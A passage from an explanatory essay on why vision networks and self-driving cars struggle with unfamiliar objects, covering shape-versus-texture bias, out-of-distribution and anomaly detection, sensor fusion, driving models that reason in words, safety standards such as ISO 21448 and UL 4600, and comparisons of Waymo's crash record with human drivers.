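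The researchers then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a cue. ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate on most kinds of distorted pictures, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both sets and then briefly on the originals raised that accuracy to 76.7%. The texture bias was therefore not built into the network's design, and correcting it did not have to reduce accuracy.

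Those networks are old, but reliance on detail also appeared in the rotation test. The vision networks mislabelled a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, probably because its legs look like matches, although the rest of its structure does not.

### Photographs from people's homes

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph household objects at home, following phone instructions that varied the room, the object's rotation and the camera position all at once. The 50,000 photographs cover 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, leading classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own pictures. In a preliminary check, seven people scored about 95%.

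Barbu and colleagues attributed much of the drop to the unusual rooms, rotations and viewpoints. As evidence, they ranked the four rooms by accuracy for each category and found that the best room averaged about 15 points higher than the worst. But ranking creates a gap even by chance, and the gap can be large here because each room has only about 40 of the roughly 160 photographs in a category. A classifier whose true accuracy was 29% in every room, matching ResNet-152's overall score, would still average a gap of about 15 points between its best and worst rooms. ObjectNet therefore shows a large drop, but not how much each change contributed. Poor indoor lighting or unusual designs of household objects could account for some of the drop.

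Newer models have narrowed the gap. *DINOv3* reports a score 13 points higher than its predecessor, DINOv2. It also reports that SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder now beat the best network trained on human labels. *Perception Encoder* (2025) notes that the usual version of the test includes only the categories shared with ImageNet, which rewards models for being good at those. It presents a version with all 313 categories.

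### Answers from expectation

Vision-language models can also rely on what is usual, as the illusion tests described earlier found. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested this by showing five models pictures of four-legged animals, along with versions altered to add a fifth leg, and asking whether each was an animal with four legs. The models were right about every original but only 25% of the altered pictures. The question exaggerates the problem, since a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered versions. In a separate counting test, removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which suggests that a familiar scene encourages the usual answer.

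*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair had an ordinary picture and one altered only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. The questions offered four possible counts because models tend to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions. People got 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones right. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones.

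Poor counting explains only some of this. If the models were simply miscounting, their errors should have been spread over several numbers, but 77% of the errors on altered pictures gave the usual count. Models gave the usual count for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with a part added.

Alzahrani and colleagues then changed one thing at a time to find the cause. Writing "animal" instead of "parrot" in the question made almost no difference, so the name was not prompting the usual answer. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 4.3 points, which suggests that recognising the animal was part of the problem. Warning the models that some images were digitally altered also added 4.3 points, and letting four of them reason before answering added 3.8. The models gave less weight to the relevant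 parts of the image when they answered with the usual count. Artificially increasing that weight helped, so some of the evidence they needed was available inside the network but underused.

In 2026 tests, models did much worse on altered pictures than on ordinary ones, though the tests did not include the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 5 got 96.9% of the ordinary pictures right, the best score of any model tested, but only 47.5% of the altered ones. The open-weight Gemma-4-31B got 64.6% of the altered ones right. Both ran without reasoning in the main test. The newer Sonnet 5.5 did well on questions of physical fact in Watanabe's illusion study, so newer models may do better here too.

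For a driving model, a similar test would replace the camera images with ones from another street and leave the speed and route instructions unchanged. If the correct decision is to keep going in 90% of the recorded situations, a model that always keeps going will score 90% without using the camera. The test should therefore measure how far the score falls when the images are replaced. If it hardly falls, the model is relying mostly on its other inputs and on which decision is usually correct.

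*VLDrive* (2025) presents a model that drives in a simulator by following natural-language instructions, and identifies weak visual comprehension as the main bottleneck in such systems. This weakness could mean that a model misinterprets the camera image or that it ignores the image altogether. Replacing the image with a different one would distinguish the two, because only a model that uses the image would change its decisions.

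### Whether more data would be enough

A developer could reply that the networks in these experiments failed from a lack of data rather than a lack of understanding. ImageNet contains few overturned buses, and a person who had learned about the world only from ImageNet might do no better. The texture experiment supports this reply, because ResNet-50 learned to use shape, with no change to its design, when it was trained on pictures in which texture didn't help identify the object.

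That experiment changed the kind of data, not the amount. Adding more data of the same kind often helped little. When Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and then all of the cropped pictures from their ten sites, accuracy at new sites rose only from 80.6% to 83.0% and then 83.4%. They estimated that a classifier needed about 500 examples of a species to reach a given error rate at familiar sites, and 10,000 to reach it at new ones. They expected pictures from many more sites to narrow the gap. The effect of unusual companions was also slightly larger for OpenCLIP, trained on about two billion captioned images, than for the similar CLIP, trained on 400 million.

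Training on unusual cases helps more, but its benefits can be narrow. Alcorn and colleagues retrained the AlexNet network with odd poses of their 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same categories, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned about particular objects, such as one school bus, rather than about school buses in general. But the researchers had only 30 objects to train on, and hundreds of different buses might have been enough for it to recognize new ones.

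Gairola and colleagues got better results by pasting objects into training pictures. The table shows how much DINOv3's score fell after each kind of training when objects appeared with others they are not usually seen with.

| Training | Gap on real photographs | Gap on generated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.5 points | 22.2 points |
| With randomly chosen objects pasted in | 4.1 points | −0.7 points |
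| With unlikely objects pasted in, plus some generated scenes | 3.9 points | −0.8 points |

Random pasting eliminated the gap on generated scenes, and the researchers' own refinement (last row) added little. Most of the gap on real photographs remained, perhaps partly because the photographs are harder for everyone. This is difficult to judge because the researchers tested people only on generated scenes.

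With 40 milliseconds to view a rotated object, people did about as badly as the vision networks, but Ollikka and colleagues found that the two groups made different mistakes. People confused a jellyfish with a lampshade, which has a similar outline, while details tended to mislead the networks. People also did better with more time, whereas a network that processes an image in a single pass gives the same answer however long it has. With no limit, people took about two seconds, including the time to read the names and press a key. On the road, as with the pedal car, a driver who is unsure what something is can brake while working it out.

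Most people have seen few overturned buses, if any, so direct experience can't explain how easily they recognise one. But they have seen cups, shoes and toy cars upside down. If they apply what they learned from those objects to buses, it is fair to test whether a network can do the same.

An experiment could test this by training copies of one network on four equally large sets of pictures, each including many upright school buses. The first set would contain no overturned objects. The second would also show one bus from every angle, the third a thousand different buses from every angle, and the fourth a thousand other kinds of object from every angle but no overturned buses. The test would use overturned buses that appeared in none of the sets. The second set is close to what Alcorn and colleagues tried, so the third and fourth would provide the new evidence.

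| Accuracy on new overturned buses | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| High after training on a thousand other objects | The network can apply what it learns about rotation to a new category, and had lacked the data to learn it |
| High only after training on a thousand buses | More data works, but developers must supply it for each category |
| Low after both | The network's design or training method is at fault, or it needs far more data |

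In the second case, "lack of data" would be correct but of limited use to a carmaker, which would have to anticipate every category and every unusual condition. Repeating the experiment with more and more objects would show whether the third case depended only on the number of objects.

That experiment would test only the networks' labels. A driver who recognises an overturned school bus also knows that it won't pull away and that children may be climbing out of the windows. The researchers could therefore connect each network to the same prediction software, train the software only on upright vehicles, and check whether it predicts that the overturned bus will stay where it is.

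## Handling objects that fit no known category

A car whose network can't recognise an overturned school bus could still avoid hitting it if the software detected that the object fitted none of its categories. An ordinary classifier can't detect this, because it divides a total probability of 100% among the categories it has learned. If those are "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle", it has to label a sofa lying in the road as one of the three.

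Developers can add a check for unfamiliar objects. The network produces a raw score, or logit, for each category. The software combines the logits into one number that measures how familiar the input is, then compares that number with a threshold. Developers often choose the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. The software labels anything that fails "unknown", and the planner needs a rule for unknown objects, such as slowing down and keeping clear.

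### Two measures of unfamiliarity

The simplest measure is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any category. If $f_k(x)$ is the logit for category $k$, this maximum-softmax score is

$$s(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}}.$$

A low confidence score suggests that the input is unfamiliar. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that the score tended to be lower for unfamiliar inputs and for mistakes. But when they fed random noise to a network that classified handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

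Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a different way to combine the logits, called the energy score:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}.$$

$T$ is a constant, usually 1. Higher energy suggests a less familiar input. The softmax score depends only on the differences between the logits, so it stays the same if they all fall by six. The energy score also depends on how large the logits are. The table shows the effect with invented logits. Suppose one method accepts an input as familiar if its softmax score is at least 60%, and the other accepts it if its energy is below −8.

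| Object | Logits for pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle | Softmax score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult on foot | 10, 4, 2 | 99.7% | −10.0 |
| Adult pushing a bicycle | 10, 10, 2 | 50% | −10.7 |
| Rolled carpet propped upright | 4, −2, −4 | 99.7% | −4.0 |
| Child in a pedal car | 5, 5, 4 | 42% | −5.9 |

The softmax check accepts the carpet as a pedestrian and flags the adult with the bicycle, who is a familiar sight but hard to label. The energy check gets all four right. But a real network might give the pedal car a logit of 10 for "vehicle", and then neither check would flag it.

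Liu and colleagues tested both scores on a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, using six collections of unfamiliar pictures. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, the softmax check also accepted 51% of the unfamiliar ones, and the energy check accepted 33%. The energy check's figure fell to 3.3% after they trained the network further to assign high energy to a large set of unrelated pictures.

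*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that no such score can reliably flag unfamiliar objects, because a classifier learns only what separates its own categories. A network trained to tell cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes either from a dog, so it may confidently label a dog "truck". Across 14 image classifiers, checks based on logits accepted an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures as familiar.

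Researchers who tried adding an "anything else" category found that it worked only for objects like the examples used in training. They taught a network "keyboard", "porcupine" and a third category made up of cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in the third category but struggled with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. On the road, the next strange object may resemble none of those used in training. By the researchers' argument, no check can be guaranteed to catch every unknown object, but one that catches some may still be worth having if its false alarms are tolerable.

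### Marking the unknown parts of a street scene

Anomaly segmentation marks the pixels in an image that belong to no known category. Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2024) write in *Mask2Anomaly* that judging each pixel separately causes many false alarms, and their method classifies whole regions instead.

A recent system, described by Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, does not rely on a classifier's logits. Two versions of the DINOv3 vision model turn each patch of the image into a list of numbers, $z$. A statistical model then estimates how common such numbers are in each of the 19 Cityscapes categories used for training, and adds up the results:

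$$p(z) = \sum_y p(z \mid y)\,P(y).$$

Here $P(y)$ is the share of the training data in category $y$. A low $p(z)$ marks the patch as anomalous. Another network, SAM3, outlines the objects in the image so that the software can average the scores within each outline.

SAM3 also receives the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and the software cancels any alarm in the areas that SAM3 labels with them. In one scene this removed a false alarm about a drawing on the road. But it could also cancel a correct alarm, such as one about a painted ceiling that SAM3 labelled "sky".

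Most tests of such systems use a few public benchmarks. For the oldest of the main ones, *Lost and Found* (2016), Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues placed objects such as pallets, tyres and toys on German streets. They cited an estimate that lost cargo killed about 150 people in the United States in 2011. Fishyscapes combines some of their pictures with street scenes into which researchers pasted objects. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that Fishyscapes has 30 public images for validation and 1,000 hidden ones for testing.

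Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) created the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* benchmark to provide more variety. Its anomaly track covers strange objects anywhere in the scene, and its obstacle track covers anything on the road ahead. *CODA* (2022) consists of real driving scenes with uncommon objects, such as a dog crossing the street.

| Benchmark | Contents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 2,104 labelled frames, 37 kinds of obstacle | Share of each obstacle's area found | About 40%, with three false alarms per frame (2016) |
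| Fishyscapes | Pasted objects, and pictures from Lost and Found | Average precision | 99.6% and 89.1% on validation images (2026) |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 100 images, 26 kinds of object | Average precision | 96.3% (2024) |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 327 images, 31 kinds of object | Average precision | 95.5% (2026) |
| CODA | 1,500 scenes with about four unusual objects each | Average recall | At most 12.8% (2022) |

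Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. UNO, an older method, has the best result on the anomaly track, and the system of Delić and colleagues has the best on the obstacle track. Both do far better than the simple softmax score. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) lists softmax among methods that score below 15 out of 100 on the anomaly track and below 12 on the obstacle track, on a measure combining precision and recall. CODA's figure is for detectors trained on common road users, so it is a poor guide to current systems.

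Systems that score well on SegmentMeIfYouCan do not perform as well on other streets. Delić and colleagues also tested on ISSU, a larger and newer benchmark. After training on Cityscapes, UNO had an average precision of 37% and 56% on ISSU's two sets of general anomalies. It had to flag more than 92% of the normal pixels to find 95% of the anomalous ones, compared with 2% on SegmentMeIfYouCan. Their own system flagged 17% to 20% of the normal pixels, but its average precision was only about 30%.

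Pixel scores also don't measure how well a system separates one object from another, which a car must do to follow each one. *OoDIS* (2024) added labels for individual objects to the SegmentMeIfYouCan images. On the anomaly track, Delić and colleagues' system has an average precision of 95.9% for pixels but 17.7% for objects.

A system's score also depends on how the labels are defined. Chan and colleagues counted everything that fits a Cityscapes category as normal, and Cityscapes labels someone in a roofless car as a rider. A system that flagged the child in an open pedal car would therefore lose marks on the anomaly track but gain them on the obstacle track, where everything standing on the road counts. Lost and Found labels children as anomalies but not other people, so Chan and colleagues removed the pictures of children from the version they used.

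### Why most alarms can be false

Unknown objects are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Take an image of 1,000,000 pixels, of which 5,000 show something anomalous. A detector that finds 95% of the anomalous pixels and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 4,750 correctly and 49,750 wrongly. Only about 9% of the flagged pixels are anomalous. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the pixels is anomalous, the share of alarms that are right is

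$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)},$$

where TPR is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector finds and FPR the share of normal pixels that it wrongly flags.

This makes benchmark scores hard to apply to the road. About 14% of the labelled pixels on the anomaly track are anomalous, because many of its objects are large. At UNO's false-positive rate of 2%, about 89% of the pixels flagged on that track would be correct, compared with 19% in the image above, where only 0.5% of the pixels are anomalous. The obstacle track is more realistic, since obstacles fill only about 0.3% of its labelled area. The best false-positive rate on that track is 0.04%. At that rate, about 400 pixels in the image above would be flagged wrongly, and 92% of the flagged pixels would be correct.

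Every image in these benchmarks contains an anomaly, but most images a car records on the road do not. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows an unknown object, and a detector finds 95% of those objects but also raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary images. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct, so a car that braked hard for every alarm would be unusable.

Waiting for a second image helps. An alarm in two consecutive images would be right about 47% of the time if the detector's errors in them were independent, but errors tend to persist from one image to the next, as they do when detectors miss children. Instead of waiting, the car could slow gently for a doubtful alarm and brake hard only for a confirmed one.

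Delić and colleagues' system is also much too slow for use in a car. It takes 7.7 seconds to process an image on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels 103 metres in that time. Outlining the objects accounts for three quarters of the processing time.

### Detecting occupied space

A car can also avoid an object without naming it, by detecting that something solid is in the way. Pinggera and colleagues did this with a stereo camera. For each small patch of the image, their software compared two explanations of the left and right pictures $I$. Either the patch showed a surface close to level, which the car could drive over ($H_f$), or it showed a steeper one ($H_o$). The software reported an obstacle when the second explanation fitted sufficiently better:

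$$\ln p(I; H_o) - \ln p(I; H_f) > \ln\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much better the fit has to be. This could detect objects as low as 5 centimetres from 20 metres away. It still missed a length of timber lying flat on the road.

One test scene contained a Bobby Car, a plastic ride-on toy popular in Germany. All the methods compared detected it, although none had a category for toys. A child's pedal car is bigger, so these methods should find it easily.

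More recent systems use occupancy networks, which divide the space around the car into small cubes and predict which are filled. Tesla presented one in 2022. These networks learn from examples, so unfamiliar shapes can still cause errors, but predicting whether a cube is filled is much simpler than identifying the object.

The planner still has to forecast where the filled cubes will go. If it assumes the pedal car will keep its present speed and direction, it won't allow for the child turning or climbing out. If it assumes any unknown object could move at 2 metres per second in any direction, then within three seconds the object could be anywhere in a circle 6 metres in radius. That would be prudent for the child, but the car would also give a cardboard box 6 metres of room. To treat the child and the box differently, the software needs some concept of things that move by themselves. It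 also needs a way to identify fragile objects, in case the car can't avoid everything.

### Combining sensors

Sensors that work in different ways can check one another. An early example is *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), which took a system that found small obstacles by their geometry and added a network that learned their appearance.

The benefit depends on how the software combines the results. Suppose a camera and a lidar make independent errors, each missing 5% of obstacles and raising a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes.

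| Rule | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5% | 1% |
| React if either reports an obstacle | 0.25% | 2% |
| React only if both do | 9.75% | 0.01% |

A car could slow down when either sensor reports an obstacle and brake hard only when both do, which would combine the strengths of the two rules. However, the sensors' errors overlap, because a small, dark, low object is hard for both to detect.

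For the pedal car, the most useful signal might be a conflict between the sensors. The camera software might report a vehicle while the lidar measures something barely a metre long, far too short for a real car. That should lower the system's confidence in the label. The system would need knowledge that neither sensor provides to work out that a metre-long vehicle probably has a child in it.

Unknown objects are difficult to handle even with three-dimensional data. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 real driving scenes with several types of sensor, at night and in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather. They found that objects missing from the training data remain a major challenge for current systems.

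### Detectors that accept any description

Open-vocabulary detectors compare parts of an image with descriptions in ordinary words. One network turns the image region into a list of numbers $v$, another turns the description into a list $t$, and training on captioned pictures makes the two lists similar when they match. The usual measure of similarity is

$$\cos(v,t) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert t \rVert}.$$

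A developer could add "child in a toy car" to such a detector without collecting or labelling any pictures. The detector would probably find the pedal car, since captioned photographs of children in toy cars are common online.

These models have also improved anomaly segmentation. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, to filter out false alarms without retraining. On Fishyscapes pictures of lost cargo, the method's average precision was 50 points higher than that of Maskomaly, an earlier method that also needs no retraining. On the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, the two were about equal.

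A detector given only the descriptions "car", "cyclist" and "person walking" would have to choose among them, just as it would with fixed categories. A longer list raises the chance of a false match, and a broad description such as "something dangerous" is hard to match to pixels. Even the right description does not include a forecast of how the object will move. "Child in a toy car" would help the planner only if a developer had linked those words to sudden turns and a wide passing gap, or if another model could infer the link.

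### Driving models that reason in words

Vision-language models may be able to make that inference. A driving model of this type takes in camera images, describes the scene in words, predicts what might happen and then produces a path for the car. Given images of the pedal car, it might describe a small child in a toy at the edge of the road, predict that the child may swerve or climb out, and conclude that the car should slow down and leave plenty of room. Of all the approaches, this is the closest to how a human driver would think.

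Waymo published a dataset in 2025 for testing such models on rare events. Its 4,021 recordings, about 12 hours in total, show situations that occur in less than 0.03% of daily driving. A model has to plan the car's path for the next five seconds. Human raters scored several possible paths from 0 to 10, and the model's score depends on how closely its path matches the ones they preferred. Poutine, a vision-language model with three billion parameters built by Rowe and colleagues, won Waymo's 2025 challenge with a score of 7.99. On a separate validation set, the recorded cars' actual paths scored 8.13.

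That is an impressive result for a small model, but a near-human average does not show that the model is nearly as safe as a human driver, because it could match the raters in almost every scene and still hit a child in one. The recordings also do not change in response to the model's choices, so a small error cannot lead to a dangerous situation as it can on a real road.

In other tests, the model's decisions affect what happens next. Nvidia tested its Alpamayo-R1 model (2025), which writes out causes and effects before planning, in simulation and on the road. In difficult cases, it planned up to 12% more accurately than a similar model that produced only a path. It responded in about a tenth of a second, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 1.3 metres, so reasoning in words can be fast enough for driving. Nvidia released an open model in the same series in January 2026.

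A model might explain that it should give the child room and then choose a path that passes too close. It might also default to a familiar path and add a plausible reason that had no effect on the choice. Researchers could test whether the explanation affects the path by editing it, for example by replacing "child in a toy car" with "parked toy car", and checking whether the path changes. These models still need the concept of a child, but they may already have learned a good one from text and pictures unrelated to driving.

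### Asking which rule was meant

None of these methods determines what a category should cover when its examples fit more than one definition. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who co-founded Aligned AI, calls extending a concept to new situations "concept extrapolation". In his approach, the system looks for several rules that fit its training data equally well, identifies where they give different results, and finds out which one people meant.

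Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In the training levels the coin is always at the far right, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. Ordinary agents often learn to go right, and run past the coin in new levels where it is somewhere else. The researchers reported that their agent learned to go for the coin without receiving any rewards in the new levels.

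Lee, Yao and Finn proposed a related method for classifiers in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). In simplified form, it trains two rules $f$ and $g$ together to minimise

$$L(f) + L(g) - \lambda \Pr_{x \in U}\big[f(x) \neq g(x)\big],$$

where $L$ is the error on labelled examples, $U$ is a set of new examples without labels, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards disagreement. Both rules must fit the old data but differ as much as possible on the new.

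For the sky, such a method might find both the colour rule and the open-air rule. Given unlabelled film from inside buildings, the software would detect that the two rules disagree about blue ceilings and show one of these ceilings to a developer, whose answer would eliminate the colour rule. If each answer eliminated half the remaining rules, four answers would reduce 16 rules to one. Unlike writing a special test for painted ceilings, this method would not require the developer to think of them beforehand. But the film has to include such ceilings, and the training has to find the open-air rule. Many of the disagreements might also concern trivial matters, such as how dark the picture is.

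The pedal car's occupant would count as a pedestrian if the word means "a person without the protection of a real vehicle", but not if it means "a person on foot". A developer who remembers that the category exists to prevent injuries would choose the first definition. Until someone chooses, the self-driving car could treat anything as a pedestrian if at least one plausible rule did. This could make it too cautious, because a large enough collection of rules will include one that counts a postbox as a pedestrian. Even after the label is settled, the same ambiguity would arise in predicting movement, since "pedestrians can step sideways" and "people sitting in something cannot" may both fit the software's data.

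### What safety standards require

Two voluntary standards cover unknown situations directly. One of them, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera works perfectly but its software can't interpret a pedal car. The standard sorts situations by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

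| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The developer has tested a pedal car and the system fails | The developer has tested it and the system copes |
| Unknown | The system would fail, but nobody has thought of pedal cars | The system would cope, but nobody has checked |

Developers have to shrink both hazardous groups and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can shrink the known group by improving the system or restricting where it operates. To shrink the unknown group, they have to use varied testing before release and monitoring afterwards to find situations nobody has listed.

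Searching public roads for situations that a network handles badly is slow, and deliberately seeking out dangerous ones is risky. Kowol (2023), in *Improving Neural Networks for Automated Driving using Corner Cases and Sensorfusion*, therefore used a driving simulator and two human drivers to find them. A simulator makes it easy to vary the weather, the traffic and how well people obey the rules, although its images and movements are not fully realistic.

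Developers can't count the situations they don't know about, but they can estimate how often new ones will turn up. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly

$$\frac{N_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations so far and $N_1$ the number of kinds seen exactly once. If a fleet has recorded 10,000 strange objects, and 300 kinds have appeared only once, about 3% of the next strange objects will be of a kind it has never recorded. This assumes that conditions stay the same, so a move to a new city would make the estimate too low. It also gives no indication of how dangerous the new objects will be.

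The safety standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe. Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise collision appeared earlier, helped write the standard. It lists hazards and weaknesses that developers must address or justify leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment of the argument. It does not prescribe a particular sensor or a maximum error rate.

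Developers also have to monitor whether the argument's assumptions hold once the vehicles are on the road. A company might argue, for example, that its cars average less than one case per 100,000 miles of leaving a road user unclassified for more than a second. If the fleet's records showed a higher rate, the company would have to investigate and revise the safety case, even if nobody had been hurt. That could reveal a problem with pedal cars before a collision did, provided the company's cars recorded when their classifications were uncertain or kept changing.

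Both standards rely on the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a vehicle is designed to operate. Fraunhofer IKS's *What happens when AI fails to deliver?* explains that the car has to monitor these conditions as it drives. If they are no longer met, a system with a driver on standby can hand over control, and one without has to slow down and stop somewhere safe. Monitoring works well for heavy rain or an unmapped road, but a child in a pedal car on a dry residential street would not trigger a handover or a stop, because the weather, the road and the speed are all within limits. Developers could restrict the domain to a list of permitted road users, but the car would still have to recognise that the pedal car matched none of them.

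## How much of the risk comes from shallow concepts

The safety standards don't specify how much a car has to understand. A developer could try to give it a better concept of a child in a pedal car, or rely on good sensors, low speeds and quick braking.

### The argument over common sense

Melanie Mitchell, who saw the billboard stop sign as evidence of a weakness in AI, argued for better concepts in an essay that The Next Web republished as *Snowmen can't walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (2021). She imagined a driver who rounds a bend and sees something in the road. The driver can go over a paper bag but should steer around broken glass. The driver should stop for a dog, while pigeons will probably fly away. If a ball bounces into the road, a child may be running after it. Mitchell called the knowledge behind these decisions common sense and noted that babies acquire much of its core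 in their first 18 months. She doubted that more training data or explicit rules would give cars the same ability, and suggested that machines might have to learn more like babies.

In *How do you teach a car that a snowman won't walk across*, Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, called it a myth that people share core common-sense knowledge and that a car needs it. A driver who trusts common sense and drives through a pile of leaves may hit a hidden tree trunk, then say that "nobody could have predicted" it. Downes expected AI to learn a different common sense, focused on road safety.

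The tree trunk example is a fair warning about overconfident drivers, but knowing that leaves can hide a trunk is also knowledge about the world. Downes accepts that a car will need some common sense. He and Mitchell mainly disagree about whether this common sense must resemble a person's, and whether a machine can acquire it without learning as a child does.

To be safe, a car has to avoid things that may be about to appear as well as those already in front of it, and predicting them requires some knowledge of balls, buses and children. If a ball rolls into the road, hitting it would do little harm, but a child may be running after it. The Waymos that passed stopped school buses hit nothing, but a child could have stepped into their path. A car that simply avoided every object, whatever it was, would miss these dangers and would also brake needlessly for paper bags.

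### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

The safety record of self-driving cars is the best evidence of how well they can do without human common sense. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts 7 crashes in which a pedestrian was injured, whoever was at fault, and estimates that human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance. These figures do not apply to robotaxis in general, because Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage for a good comparison.

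That estimate starts with police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without that correction, the estimate for human drivers would be about 63 pedestrian crashes, and Waymo's 7 would still be 89% fewer.

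Kusano and colleagues (2025) used similar methods in a peer-reviewed paper, which Waymo summarised when a journal accepted it. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took a different approach in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers. They read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They then compared the driverless Waymo crashes that passed this test with police records of human drivers' crashes.

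| Analysis | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Pedestrian crashes, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Any reported injury | 92% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any reported injury | 93% fewer (7 against 93) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 50 million | Serious enough to report to police | 76% fewer (1 against about 4) |

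Teoh and colleagues found an overall crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their pedestrian figure is based on a single crash, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 97% fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers to 69% more.

Waymo's estimate implies that human drivers have 0.34 pedestrian crashes per million miles, four times the 0.08 that Teoh and colleagues found. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Much of the rest probably arises because Waymo's method gives more weight to busy city districts, while Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas. Waymo's weighting is reasonable because its cars drive mostly in such districts. Even at the lower rate, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 7, which is 69% fewer. Their advantage is therefore very likely real, but its size depends heavily on which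 human rate is used.

Empty cars also improve Waymo's injury figures. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the severity of automated and human-driven crashes and found that the lack of occupants explained about 42% of the difference in how often someone was hurt. This effect matters little for pedestrian injuries, because the person at risk is outside the car.

Mitchell wrote that being hit from behind was the most common accident for self-driving cars, and attributed this partly to sudden stops for harmless objects. Front-to-rear crashes still make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers, but mainly because Waymo has so few crashes of other kinds. In the data from Teoh and colleagues, other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, although the uncertainty interval just includes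 no difference. Any needless braking has therefore not made Waymos more likely to be rear-ended than ordinary cars.

Overall, the record supports Downes's view that a car can drive more safely than people without learning as a baby does. It is weaker evidence that a car needs no human common sense, because Waymo's remote staff supply some when the software sends them a request for help. Waymo's software has also changed since Mitchell wrote. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reported that the software uses both fast and slow AI models to predict what other road users will do. Waymo published that description after several incidents in which its cars killed pets. Figures for human injuries do not include those deaths.

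Teoh and colleagues' data also suggest a rough limit on how many crashes shallow concepts could have caused. They judged that the Waymo was the main contributor in 5 of the 64 driverless crashes and possibly in another 5. If those judgements are right, failures in the car's concepts, sensors, planning or anything else were the main cause of at most 16% of the crashes, or about one crash per five million miles. The limit is approximate because the companies wrote the crash descriptions, and because a car that was not the main contributor might still have avoided a crash by understanding the situation better.

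### Rare failures in a good average

A fleet's overall crash rate is

$$R = \sum_k q_k r_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the share of miles driven in situation $k$ and $r_k$ is the crash rate there. If a situation is rare enough, even a very high crash rate in it hardly changes the total.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the pedestrian crashes expected from human drivers involves a child in a toy car. Human drivers would then be expected to have 0.093 such crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The table assumes that Waymo's cars had 7 other pedestrian crashes, and shows the results if they were as dangerous to these children as human drivers, 10 times as dangerous, or 100 times as dangerous.

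| Danger to children in toy cars, compared with human drivers | Expected crashes with them | Chance of none so far | Overall reduction in pedestrian crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
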